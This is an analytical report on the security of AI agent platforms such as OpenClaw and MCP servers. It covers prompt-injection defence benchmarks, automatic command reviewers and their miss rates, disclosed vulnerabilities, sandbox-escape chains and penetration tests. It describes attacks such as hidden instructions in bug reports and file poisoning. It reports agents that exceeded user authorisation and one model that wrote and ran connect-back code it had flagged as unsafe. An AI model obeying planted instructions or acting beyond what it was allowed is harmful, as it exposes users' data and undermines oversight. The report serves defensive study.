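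Wang, Xu and colleagues separately tested markers around untrusted text and protective instructions on either side of the prompt. For Llama 3.1, the markers cut the strongest attack's success rate from 66.8% to 33.5%, and the instructions cut it to 22.0%. The agents still called some tool in at least 93.8% of trials, but this doesn't show that they finished the user's task.

### Hardened platforms, and whether the fault lies in the architecture

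Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, compared defences built into the software. They ran 406 attack tasks on three platforms: a March 2026 version of OpenClaw; NemoClaw, which runs tools under a different user account from the main process; and SeClaw, a stripped-down relative with a container sandbox and several scanners. They counted an attack as successful if it leaked planted fake credentials into places such as replies, outgoing messages and logs, altered the agent's later behaviour, or overrode the user's request. The table gives the overall success rates.

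| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

On average, NemoClaw's separate accounts lowered the rate by only 1.8 percentage points, probably because they don't control what the agent sends out. NemoClaw made more difference in *AutoRedClaw*, which tested attempts to poison the agent's files. With GPT-5.4, attempts to poison the operating-rules file succeeded 70.0% of the time on OpenClaw and 40.0% on NemoClaw.

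SeClaw's average was 18.6 points below OpenClaw's. Much of the difference came from SeClaw not loading plugins, which are pieces of code that skills on OpenClaw could include and that run inside the main process. Malicious plugins succeeded in every test on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whatever the model, and in none on SeClaw. SeClaw's users can't use the useful plugins either.

The scanners had mixed results. On the attacks each was meant to stop, SeClaw's check on what skills may do was associated with a 28-point fall in the attack success rate, its detection of leaks in outgoing text with a 12-point fall, and its screening of incoming text with a 6-point fall. The memory audit made almost no difference, at 1 point. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw against instructions planted in documents, where the attack success rate rose from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues attribute this to SeClaw's structured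 tools, whose required fields led the model to fill in credentials it had previously left out.

These results bear on Wang, Tu and colleagues' claim about their live study that the vulnerability is "structural rather than model-specific". Their evidence is that poisoning raised the success rate for all four models, but those models could share a weakness.

Plugins and scripts that run without the model reading them got past the best models as easily as the worst, and only a change to the software can stop them. Against planted text, the model mattered about as much as the platform in Niu and colleagues' tests. Switching from OpenClaw to SeClaw while keeping GPT-5.4 cut the overall attack success rate from 69.7% to 21.9%. Keeping OpenClaw and switching from GPT-5.4 to Opus 4.6 also cut it to 21.9%. Making both changes lowered it only to 20.9%, so about a fifth of the attacks still succeeded.

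A stricter design may stop more attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which is unrelated to SeClaw, enforces its limits outside the model. It stopped all 2,000 attacks in a standard benchmark with each of five models, while the agents completed 83.6% to 94.2% of their tasks. Without it, the attacks succeeded 49.8% to 85.4% of the time on the three models tested. This is the strongest result for any of the defences, but nobody rewrote the benchmark's attacks to get around SecureClaw.

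### ATTESTMCP and the price of isolation

Maloyan and Namiot tested ATTESTMCP, their proposed addition to MCP, on 847 scenarios with five servers and three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. ATTESTMCP checks servers' certificates, authenticates each message, labels prompts that come from servers, and restricts the flow of data between servers. It reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the certificate, while a model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond.

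The delay is negligible, but isolation has a larger cost, which Maloyan and Namiot measured separately:

| Data passing between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

According to the paper, ATTESTMCP asks the user by default, but the reported success rate for attacks across servers with ATTESTMCP is 8.7%, the same as in the row for the strictest isolation. If the headline figure of 12.4% depends on that level of isolation, the agent could lose about a third of the tasks it would otherwise complete. ATTESTMCP's other protections might instead explain the lower figure, but the paper doesn't reconcile the 8.7% rate with the default setting.

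Certificates can't prevent attacks in which a legitimate server returns a malicious document, and Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to such attacks. They did not try to attack ATTESTMCP itself, and they assumed that users would read the authorization prompts carefully.

### Approval prompts and automatic reviewers

Data from Claude Code casts doubt on that assumption. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%. Since most commands are harmless, a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they are willing to refuse when they look closely.

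Anthropic also ran an experiment, reported in the August article, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer, a separate model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

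This result comes closest to measuring how often people approve commands without reading them, but it can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it and saw no danger. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and someone who sees three prompts a day might pay more attention. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

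In Huang and colleagues' tests, Claude Desktop and Cline showed every input in their approval windows, but users had to scroll sideways to read a long one in full, so stolen text could be out of view.

In the earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The safety company Apollo Research later helped find weaknesses, and the miss rate on its attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenClaw's `auto` mode works on a similar principle, but these figures apply only to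 Claude Code.

### From one attempt to ten

A success rate per attempt can make a defence look better than it is, because an attacker may try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 12.4% that remains with ATTESTMCP, ten attempts give:

1 − (1 − 0.124)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.876¹⁰ ≈ 0.73

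The attacker has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once, and the chance passes 50% at the sixth attempt. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the public competition, the attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and needs 139 attempts to pass 50%.

Attempts may not be independent. The 12.4% is an average over hundreds of scenarios, and attacks may nearly always work in some and never in others. In the extreme case, where each attack either always works or always fails, sending the same one ten times still has a 12.4% chance of success. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated a milder effect for a very small model that easily obeyed planted instructions. At least one of ten independent attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, compared with 93.6% when the same prompt is sent ten times. Dependence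 can also favour the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure, as in *VeriGrey*, may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first, and a single poisoned memory can affect many later conversations.

The calculation also assumes ten attempts. Every laboratory test includes an attack, but nobody knows how many attacks an ordinary person's agent encounters in a year. Suppose the developer's agent reads 50 emails a day and each attack has a 12.4% chance of working. If one email in 10,000 contained an attack, the chance of at least one success within a year would be about 20%. At one in a million, it would be about 0.2%. Both frequencies are invented, and no controlled test can show which is closer to the truth.

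## What code audits and disclosed vulnerabilities show

Controlled tests mostly measure how a model behaves when someone tries to mislead it, while code auditors look for mistakes in the program around the model, such as a missing login check. An attacker can often exploit these mistakes whichever model the user has chosen.

### What a vulnerability record establishes

An entry in the CVE catalogue names a product, the affected versions, the type of mistake and usually the version that fixed it. CVE entries and audit findings show that a flaw existed, but not that anyone used it to harm a real user.

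The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a field to many vulnerability entries showing whether anyone has exploited the flaw. It marked two OpenClaw flaws from early 2026, which reporters have confused with each other, as "none" and "poc" (proof of concept, meaning that demonstration code existed). CISA made both assessments within two days of publication, so they can't reflect later attacks.

Severity scores run from 0 to 10 and combine judgements of the possible damage and the difficulty of the attack. A flaw that let websites take over OpenClaw agents scored 7.5 (high) in its CVE entry, VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.25* (2026), but 5.7 (medium) in a public database's copy of the project's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026). Both scores use the same version of the scoring system. The higher score assumes an attacker on the internet with no privileges, and the lower one assumes local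 access and some privileges. The scorers probably disagreed because the real attacker would be on the internet but working through the victim's own browser.

### The audit of OpenClaw

The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which none were critical, 2 were high severity, 16 were medium and 6 were low. OpenClaw's blog reported the results in *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit Through OpenAI's Patch the Planet Initiative*. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that post, the project fixed all the actionable problems in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

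Several causes recurred. In some cases, permissions got lost as a request passed through several steps. For example, a developer might let a colleague ask the agent questions but not run commands. If the agent hands part of a question to a background task without passing on that restriction, the task may run commands for the colleague. Permissions could also last too long. According to ClawBeat, long-running agent processes need to recheck permissions as they work so that revoking someone's access stops a task already under way.

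Another cause was that OpenClaw had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule might match one name and miss another. GitLab's advisory database records an earlier flaw, also involving names, in which OpenClaw's list of permitted Telegram users could match a username instead of the account's permanent number. A stranger can claim a username after its owner gives it up.

The auditors also found places where OpenClaw checked one object and then used another. For example, a program might confirm that a file is inside the permitted folder and then open it a moment later. If someone replaces the file in between with a pointer to the developer's SSH key, the program opens the key. OpenClaw had already had this problem repeatedly. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, lists a case from April in which an attacker could read files outside the sandbox, and another of the same type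 from June. The project may have been fixing individual cases without changing the coding practice that produced them.

None of these mistakes is unique to AI, but agents give programmers more chances to make them. One request can pass through a chat channel, a model, several tools and a background task, and the code has to keep track of who made the request at each step.

The audit was not fully independent, because Patch the Planet is OpenAI's programme, and OpenAI employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw. The auditors combined searches using OpenAI's Codex with human review, and OpenAI says that engineers on the programme check findings before they reach a project's maintainers, so the confirmed flaws are probably real. But the public summary comes from the project, and an audit can't rule out other flaws.

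### How a website could take over a local agent

OpenClaw's Gateway normally listens only on localhost, the address a computer uses for itself. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (February 2026) showed that a malicious website could still reach it through the user's browser.

A web page's code runs in the browser on the visitor's own machine. Browsers restrict what one site's code can do with another site, but they don't apply the same rule to WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections. The program that receives the connection therefore has to check which site it came from, as MCP requires of servers that use Streamable HTTP. The Gateway has its own protocol and didn't make this check for some types of client. For local connections, it also allowed unlimited wrong passwords and approved new devices without asking the user. A page could therefore guess the password, register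 as a trusted device and give the agent orders.

Oasis demonstrated the full attack, making hundreds of guesses per second. At 500 per second, trying 100,000 common passwords would take a little over three minutes. Trying every string of 16 lower-case letters and digits would take about 500 trillion years, so users whose Gateway relied on a long random token were safe from guessing. The project's advisory calls the flaw "serious, but conditional" because the user had to open a malicious page and the Gateway had to use a guessable password. Oasis writes that a password chosen by a person "doesn't stand a chance", which is true of common passwords but not of a long, unusual passphrase.

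The project released a fix within 24 hours. The Gateway now checks where browser connections come from and limits their password attempts. It also no longer pairs with them silently, except when they come from its own control page or web chat.

Localhost is a weak security boundary because it identifies only the machine a connection comes from, and that machine may be running code from dozens of websites. Oasis Security reported that in early 2026 a web page could silently open a connection to localhost in Chrome, Edge and most Firefox configurations, while Safari blocked it.

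A similar flaw appeared about two weeks later. The February fix covered direct browser connections but still allowed those passed on by a trusted proxy, an intermediary in front of the Gateway. SOUL.md, a newsletter about OpenClaw, reported on 12 March in *The patch shipped today. 40,000 instances are still exposed* (2026) that a malicious page could connect through such a proxy and inherit its identity. The project fixed this in version 2026.3.11.

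### Which flaw is CVE-2026-25253?

CSO Online's *Your personal OpenClaw agent may also be taking orders from malicious websites* (2026) gives the Oasis flaw the number CVE-2026-25253. That number belongs to an earlier flaw. The CVE entries and the two companies that disclosed the flaws agree on the details:

| | CVE-2026-25253 | CVE-2026-32025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by | depthfirst, 1 February | Oasis Security, 26 February |
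| How the attacker gets in | A link makes OpenClaw send its access token to the attacker | A web page guesses the Gateway's password |
| Fixed in version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |

MITRE (2026), which runs the CVE catalogue, describes in its entry for CVE-2026-25253 how OpenClaw took a Gateway address from a link and sent its token there without asking the user. The entry appeared almost four weeks before Oasis published anything. VulnCheck's entry for CVE-2026-32025 describes password guessing and credits a reporter called luz-oasis.

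The two attacks are easy to confuse because both start with a malicious page and can reach an agent that listens only on localhost. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains that a stolen token alone wouldn't get an outsider into a local Gateway. The researcher also used the Gateway's failure to check where WebSocket connections came from, which let the victim's browser make the connection. The January fix that depthfirst describes made OpenClaw ask the user before connecting to a new Gateway address. Part of the WebSocket problem evidently remained, since Oasis used it a month later.

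The stolen token also let depthfirst turn off OpenClaw's approval prompts and move commands out of the sandbox, because the Gateway let anyone with that token change both settings. An attacker could therefore have removed these protections even if the user had turned them on. Limits that the agent's own interface can't change, such as a separate user account or a restricted database role, would have remained.

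### Flaws in the sandbox

In May 2026, the data security company Cyera disclosed four flaws that an attacker could use one after another. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) lists malicious plugins and prompt injection among the ways to begin. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* describes four stages:

1. The attacker gets code running inside OpenShell, one of the sandboxes OpenClaw can use.
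2. Two of the flaws expose credentials and files that the sandbox should protect.
3. A third lets the attacker pose as the agent's owner, because OpenClaw doesn't properly verify a marker of ownership.
4. The fourth lets the attacker write outside the sandbox, change settings and leave a backdoor for later.

The fourth flaw scored 9.6, but The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) also lists a score of 6.3. In both this flaw and one of the stage 2 flaws, a program checks one object and uses another. The project fixed all four flaws in version 2026.4.22, about three weeks before Cyera published.

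These flaws mattered most to cautious users who had turned the sandbox on. The sandbox still helped, because an attacker needed additional flaws to get out of OpenShell, while on a default installation a successful prompt injection could already reach the user's files.

### The same mistake in five organisations' servers

Server-side request forgery is a flaw that lets an outsider choose where a server sends requests. A server inside a company's network can often reach internal systems that the outsider can't. An MCP server runs this risk when one of its tools accepts a web address, because anyone who misleads the model can influence the address it supplies.

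Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed this flaw in their MCP servers. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found all five cases. Google's public advisory confirms its case and credits him, but much of the detail on the other four comes from Mohiuddin himself. He also said that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings in October.

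The Google flaw affected MCP Toolbox for Databases, a product similar to the billing server. The Toolbox didn't check which network addresses it contacted and didn't restrict redirects, in which one address sends the request on to another. Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses.

According to Mohiuddin, a JPMorgan server had two tools that fetched documents. One accepted only approved websites, but the other fetched any address it received, even though whoever wrote the approved list evidently knew of the risk. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan's changes seem to have introduced the flaw.

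In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would keep making the same mistake. The five cases fit this prediction, but they can't show how common the flaw is without the number of servers he examined and found sound. Programmers also made this mistake in web applications long before MCP. OpenClaw had it too. In February, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* listed a request-forgery flaw in a tool for its Gateway. MCP probably makes the mistake more likely, since it encourages developers to build tools whose inputs come from a model, and a schema that requires "a web address" accepts an internal one.

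### Who should check the command that starts a server?

Developers build MCP products with Anthropic's official software kits, which exist for Python, TypeScript, Java, Rust and other languages. In April 2026, OX Security criticized these kits in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* for starting stdio servers by running whatever command the host's configuration contains. An outsider who can change the configuration of a product built with the kits can run commands on the machine.

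OX, a company that sells software security tools, describes four ways in which outsiders could do this or something similar:

- Some products had a web interface through which people could supply the command without logging in.
- Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had protections, but OX got around them.
- In some AI code editors, planted text could lead to a command running on the developer's machine.
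- OX placed a malicious test entry in 9 of the 11 MCP registries it tried.

OX ran commands on six live platforms and lists vulnerabilities in ten products. It rates nine critical and one high. Three had a fix when OX published. Two of the products share a CVE number, so its list has nine distinct numbers.

Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". OX adds that Anthropic regards the way stdio starts programs as a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking the input. Most of what is known about Anthropic's position comes from OX, so Anthropic may have made a fuller argument than the one reported here.

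There is a good case for Anthropic's view, because the purpose of the stdio transport is to start a program. A developer who adds the billing server to their own laptop's settings intends its command to run, and could have typed the same command in a terminal. The software kit receives only the command, which doesn't show whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. The product's makers can determine that, because they decided who may edit the settings. Most programming languages have a function that starts any program, and when a website passes a visitor's text to that function, people generally blame the website, not the language.

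OX bases its case on how often product makers got this wrong. A web interface for adding MCP servers looks like an ordinary settings page, and a developer may not realise that it also lets users run any program on the machine. When many teams misuse the same component, changing it may protect more people than correcting each team. OX proposes that the kits either accept only commands from an approved list or start only servers declared in advance in a manifest. Every product that adopted the new version would then get this protection.

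OX's own findings cast doubt on the approved list. Upsonic, a framework for building agents, had such a list, but OX reported that an attacker could bypass it through the arguments of `npx` and `npm`. These are common programs for downloading and running JavaScript packages, including many MCP servers, so a list without them would stop many legitimate servers from starting. A manifest would work better if only the owner could edit it, but the product would still have to enforce that. Neither proposal would help much against a malicious registry entry, because the user who installs it wants the server to run.

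OX also overstates who is at risk. It writes that the flaw allows commands to run on "any system running a vulnerable MCP implementation", but an outsider can't supply the command if only the host's owner can change its settings. Its figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is an estimate of how many could be attacked, not how many have been broken into. The page also says that both Windsurf and Cursor can be attacked without a click, then says that only Windsurf could be attacked without any action from the user.

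The exploitable mistake is therefore usually in the product that lets strangers edit the configuration, and only its makers can fix it properly. The kits should still make the mistake harder to commit. For example, a kit could require the developer to mark a command as coming from the machine's owner before the kit runs it. A careless developer could mark every command that way, but would at least have to think about where the command came from.

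### Penetration tests of closed products

Companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) on their own AI agents, so most public findings concern open-source ones. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers carried out in 2025 on unnamed closed agent products.

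One AI assistant helped developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. When a developer tagged a bug report, the assistant read it, examined the code and proposed a repair. Anyone who could file a report could hide instructions in it, using formatting that made the text invisible on the normal page but left it in the version the assistant read. The report would look harmless to the developer who tagged it. The assistant's makers had reasoned that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

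The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of the permitted programs had little-known features that ran other commands. The testers used these features to take control of the assistant's container. The container had access to copies of other customers' code, so one planted bug report could have exposed unrelated projects.

The other product let customers build their own agents and define tools in Python. The testers ran system commands through it. When they asked the model to write code that would open a connection back to them, it flagged the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The container could connect to any outside address and held internal certificates. It also kept data between sessions, which could have let one customer see another's files.

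Two products are too few to show how closed agents compare with open ones in general. The testers also had the first product's source code, though they believe a determined outsider could have learned much the same by trial and error. Still, internal reviews and stricter coding standards didn't prevent weaknesses similar to those in open-source agents. The makers of both products relied on barriers that the testers could get around, and had too few other safeguards to contain the damage.

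### Worse code or closer scrutiny?

OpenClaw has an unusually large number of disclosed flaws. On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger counted 1,309 security reports on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. The project published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 labelled critical, it published 14 and rejected 95.

Steinberger attributes many of the bad reports to researchers who want credit for a dramatic finding. But the project decides which reports are valid and rejects those that describe an agent doing what its design permits. Eykholt and colleagues, who reviewed OpenClaw's code from February, warn that a prompt injection could in theory make the agent rewrite its own settings or code and turn off its security features. They call this an intrinsic result of the agent's power to act as the user, so a count of coding errors would not include it. An agent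 whose developers promise fewer limits can also have fewer recorded vulnerabilities, because there are fewer limits to break.

Closer scrutiny clearly explains part of the total. OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars by 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, and AI has made searching for flaws much easier. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in its first week. Trail of Bits also quotes a maintainer whose project had been audited the year before and searched many times with AI since. The programme still found nine new vulnerabilities in that project in four days. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, reports that Anthropic's Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, an average of about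 20 per project. The 24 in OpenClaw's audit therefore don't look exceptional, although the searches differed in effort and in what they counted.

Some of OpenClaw's flaws were very basic, which scrutiny doesn't explain. Allowing unlimited password guesses is a well-known mistake, and so is accepting messages from a phone service without verifying the sender, another of the six flaws in Infosecurity Magazine's list. In one Slack configuration, according to GitLab's database, anyone who could send the agent a direct message could run privileged commands. Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, told CSO Online that OpenClaw's "product usefulness improved faster than security". The project's pace supports this. It had recorded more than 80,000 code changes in about nine months, nearly 300 a day, far more than a small team could review closely.

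Steinberger also said that new reports had fallen significantly by the end of April. This could mean that the code had improved or that researchers had moved on to other targets. A fairer comparison would have the same auditors spend the same time on several agents, open and closed, using the same definition of a vulnerability.

### Whether open code helps

Open code made several of these discoveries easier. depthfirst's software found the link flaw by tracing data through three source files that each looked safe alone, and another person independently reported the same bug. Anyone can also read the fixes, including the February one, which contains an exception for trusted proxies. Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because it is open. The speed of the repairs supports this, but the project also had far more attention and outside help than most open-source programs get,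 including security contributions from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent. An obscure MCP server with one author may be just as open without anyone else having read its code.

Attackers can read open code too, and a published fix shows them where older versions are weak. A company that runs a closed agent on its own servers can fix it for all its customers at once, but a fix to a local agent protects only the computers that have the new version. Someone who still runs OpenClaw 2026.2.24 with a weak Gateway password is now in more danger than before Oasis found the flaw, because the attack method is public.

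## What counts of tools, servers and exposed machines show

A flaw in an agent or server matters more when many people run that software, but nobody keeps a list of who runs what. Researchers instead count what they can observe from outside, such as published tools, downloads, machines that answer connections from the internet, and skills in registries.

### A census of public tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 MCP tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, then added servers from the Smithery registry, which gave 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unstarred projects, pages that a language model judged not to be real servers, and servers that didn't clearly describe their tools left 19,388 servers, with an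 average of about nine tools each.

The census takes its list of tools from each project's description page, so it records what authors claim their servers can do. It has only one snapshot of each server, so it can't detect later changes to a description. A published server may also have no users. In *Hunt Them All*, a study of a similar collection of over 19,000 MCP projects, the security company Trend Micro wondered whether MCP servers outnumbered their users.

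Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The model's instructions list database queries under perception, so the `query_billing` tool from the earlier example would probably count as a perception tool, even though it accepts any SQL and could delete a table if its database role allowed that.

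To check the model's work, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing its answers. When choosing between perception, reasoning and action, they agreed with the model on 81% of tools. They agreed fairly well with one another, scoring 0.7 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On field of work, they agreed with the model 74% to 78% of the time, but their agreement with one another on the same scale was only 0.32 for servers and 0.57 for tools. The classification into perception, reasoning and action is therefore more reliable than the one by field of work.

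Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools, and servers mainly for such work account for 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools and 5% of downloads. The download figure probably exaggerates the developers' share, because developers are the most likely to install a server as a package. On Smithery, which also counts remote servers' use, IT tools made up about 80% of the total.

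A 2025 survey that Stein cites gives a different picture of the same market. It questioned 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had agents in use. Of the 69 who answered a question about their agents' purpose, 48% named technology and 44% named finance and banking. Respondents could evidently name more than one field, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with shares of downloads. But a census of public tools would miss an agent that a bank builds for its own staff, because the bank has little reason to publish the tools on GitHub. The survey also found that 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened, which a count of tools can't show.

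### From reading to acting

Stein found that action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months. The increase came mostly from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer.

The UK AI Security Institute's own blog post about the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, puts the starting share at 24%, which differs from the paper's figure by three percentage points. Neither explains the difference. The post also reports AI assistance in 29% of servers, against 28% in the paper, and its count of payment servers ends in January 2026, while the paper's runs to February. They probably used slightly different versions of the data. The three-point difference hardly matters, because there were so few downloads at first (about 80,000 in January 2025, against 14 million in February 2026) that one popular server could have moved the share by that much.

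Stein's decision to call these downloads "usage" matters more. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records from npm and PyPI, the main public sources of JavaScript and Python packages. The records show how often people installed a server but not which tools their agents called, so Stein treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has 20 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages, one installation adds 20 uses to the action count and five to the perception count, even if the agent only reads pages.

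Downloads also depend heavily on a few products. Servers from established companies provide under 5% of the tools in the census but 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Among these servers, action tools' share of downloads rose even faster, from 21% to 71%, helped by products such as Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a browser. Counting every published tool equally, only 36% are action tools and 51% are perception tools.

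The trend is probably real. The model's classification errors could make the share too high or too low, but they would have to change a great deal over time to produce a 38-point rise. The census is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install servers that let an agent change things, but much weaker evidence of how often agents make such changes.

### Monitoring the tool layer

Stein proposes that governments monitor public tools to learn early what agents will soon do. For example, an independent developer published a Google Calendar server on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

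Regulators might care about MCP servers that can make payments. The number of these servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and many of the new ones handle cryptocurrencies, whose transfers are hard to reverse. Stein developed the monitoring with the Bank of England. Most action tools support work of medium consequence, such as administering computer systems, though finance was an exception. Tools for high-stakes professions often help with their less risky tasks. For example, the medical tools in the census process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

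The method needs few resources because the data is public and software can collect it. Stein recommends it for early scanning, followed by interviews, surveys and usage data from companies once something looks important. The follow-up is sensible because the census leaves out private servers, a large gap where the stakes may be highest. Stein therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

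Direct shell use is harder to correct for. When the developer's agent runs `psql` through OpenClaw's `exec` tool, nobody publishes or downloads an MCP server, so counts of servers and downloads miss it. A shell or browser tool that does appear in the census has the same entry whether the agent uses it to check the weather or to move money. As agents rely more on such general tools, a count of tools becomes less informative about any particular industry. Agents may also write their own tools as they need them, and Stein concedes that monitoring public tools would then stop being useful. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the servers created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

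Stein suggests also tracking published skills, since a skill describes a particular task even when it relies on a general tool. Employers can also inspect the computers themselves. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes how a program can read the settings files in which Claude Desktop, Codex, Cursor and similar applications list their MCP servers. This method finds private servers, even when the agent isn't running. The version evaluated reads only the files in the user's own profile, so it misses servers set up for a single project. The method also doesn't record what an agent does through its shell. Governments can't usually inspect people's computers this way.

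### Half a billion downloads a month

Anthropic and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) measure its growth by downloads of the official software kits. The protocol's release announcement of 28 July 2026 put these at close to half a billion a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gave a compatible figure of over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year.

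Neither figure measures the number of users. Programmers often test their software on a fresh virtual machine, which downloads every component again. If a team of ten runs its tests 200 times a day and each run downloads the kit, the team generates 6,000 downloads in a 30-day month. Many programs also include the kit because another component needs it, whether or not anyone uses their MCP features.

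Download counts also miss some users. Someone who connects Claude to a remote calendar server through the Claude website downloads nothing, and a company may download a package once and distribute its own copy to thousands of employees. Users' locations are just as uncertain. Stein traced about half of the PyPI downloads of servers with action tools to the United States, but a download by a rented machine in a Virginia data centre counts as American wherever the machine's user lives, and PyPI's users are mostly Western.

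Anthropic comes closer to counting people when it says that millions use the more than 950 servers in Claude's directory every day. But this figure covers only Anthropic's products, and the company doesn't explain what it counts as use. The fourfold growth in downloads is good evidence that developers are building much more with MCP than they were a year ago, though the number of users may have grown at a different rate.

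### How scanners find exposed agents

Companies such as Censys, Shodan and ZoomEye continually scan the internet. A scanner tries to connect to a large range of addresses, on the numbered ports where programs listen, and stores any replies. Researchers search these replies for a fingerprint, a feature that identifies a particular program. For OpenClaw, this might be the title of its control page.

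The method finds only instances that answer connections from the public internet. It misses OpenClaw Gateways that listen on localhost, which is the normal setting, and those behind a service such as Cloudflare Tunnel, which gives the owner remote access without opening the machine to direct connections. An exposure count is therefore a poor estimate of how many people run OpenClaw.

Bitdefender attributes the exposure to OpenClaw listening on all network connections by default. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* and OpenClaw's own documentation instead describe the default as local, though Bitdefender's description does fit the project's ready-made container images. Many exposed copies also run on rented cloud machines, which their owners need to reach remotely. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that exposed instances were heavily concentrated at major cloud and hosting providers, so the typical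 exposed agent may not be running on a laptop.

### Why the OpenClaw totals differ

Published totals range from about 21,000 to 245,000. The table lists the main ones, all from 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) report the totals from the security company SecurityScorecard. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives the total from Bitsight, another security company.

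| Date | Instances | Source of the data | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Control pages with either of two older names in the title |
| 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Bitsight | Everything observed during the period |
| Early February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Instances on 28,663 addresses |
| February peak | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Instances identified by their responses |
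| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys, searched by CyberDesserts | Replies labelled as OpenClaw on four ports |
| May | about 65,000 | Shodan, cited by Cyera | Not stated |
| May | about 180,000 | ZoomEye, cited by Cyera | Not stated |

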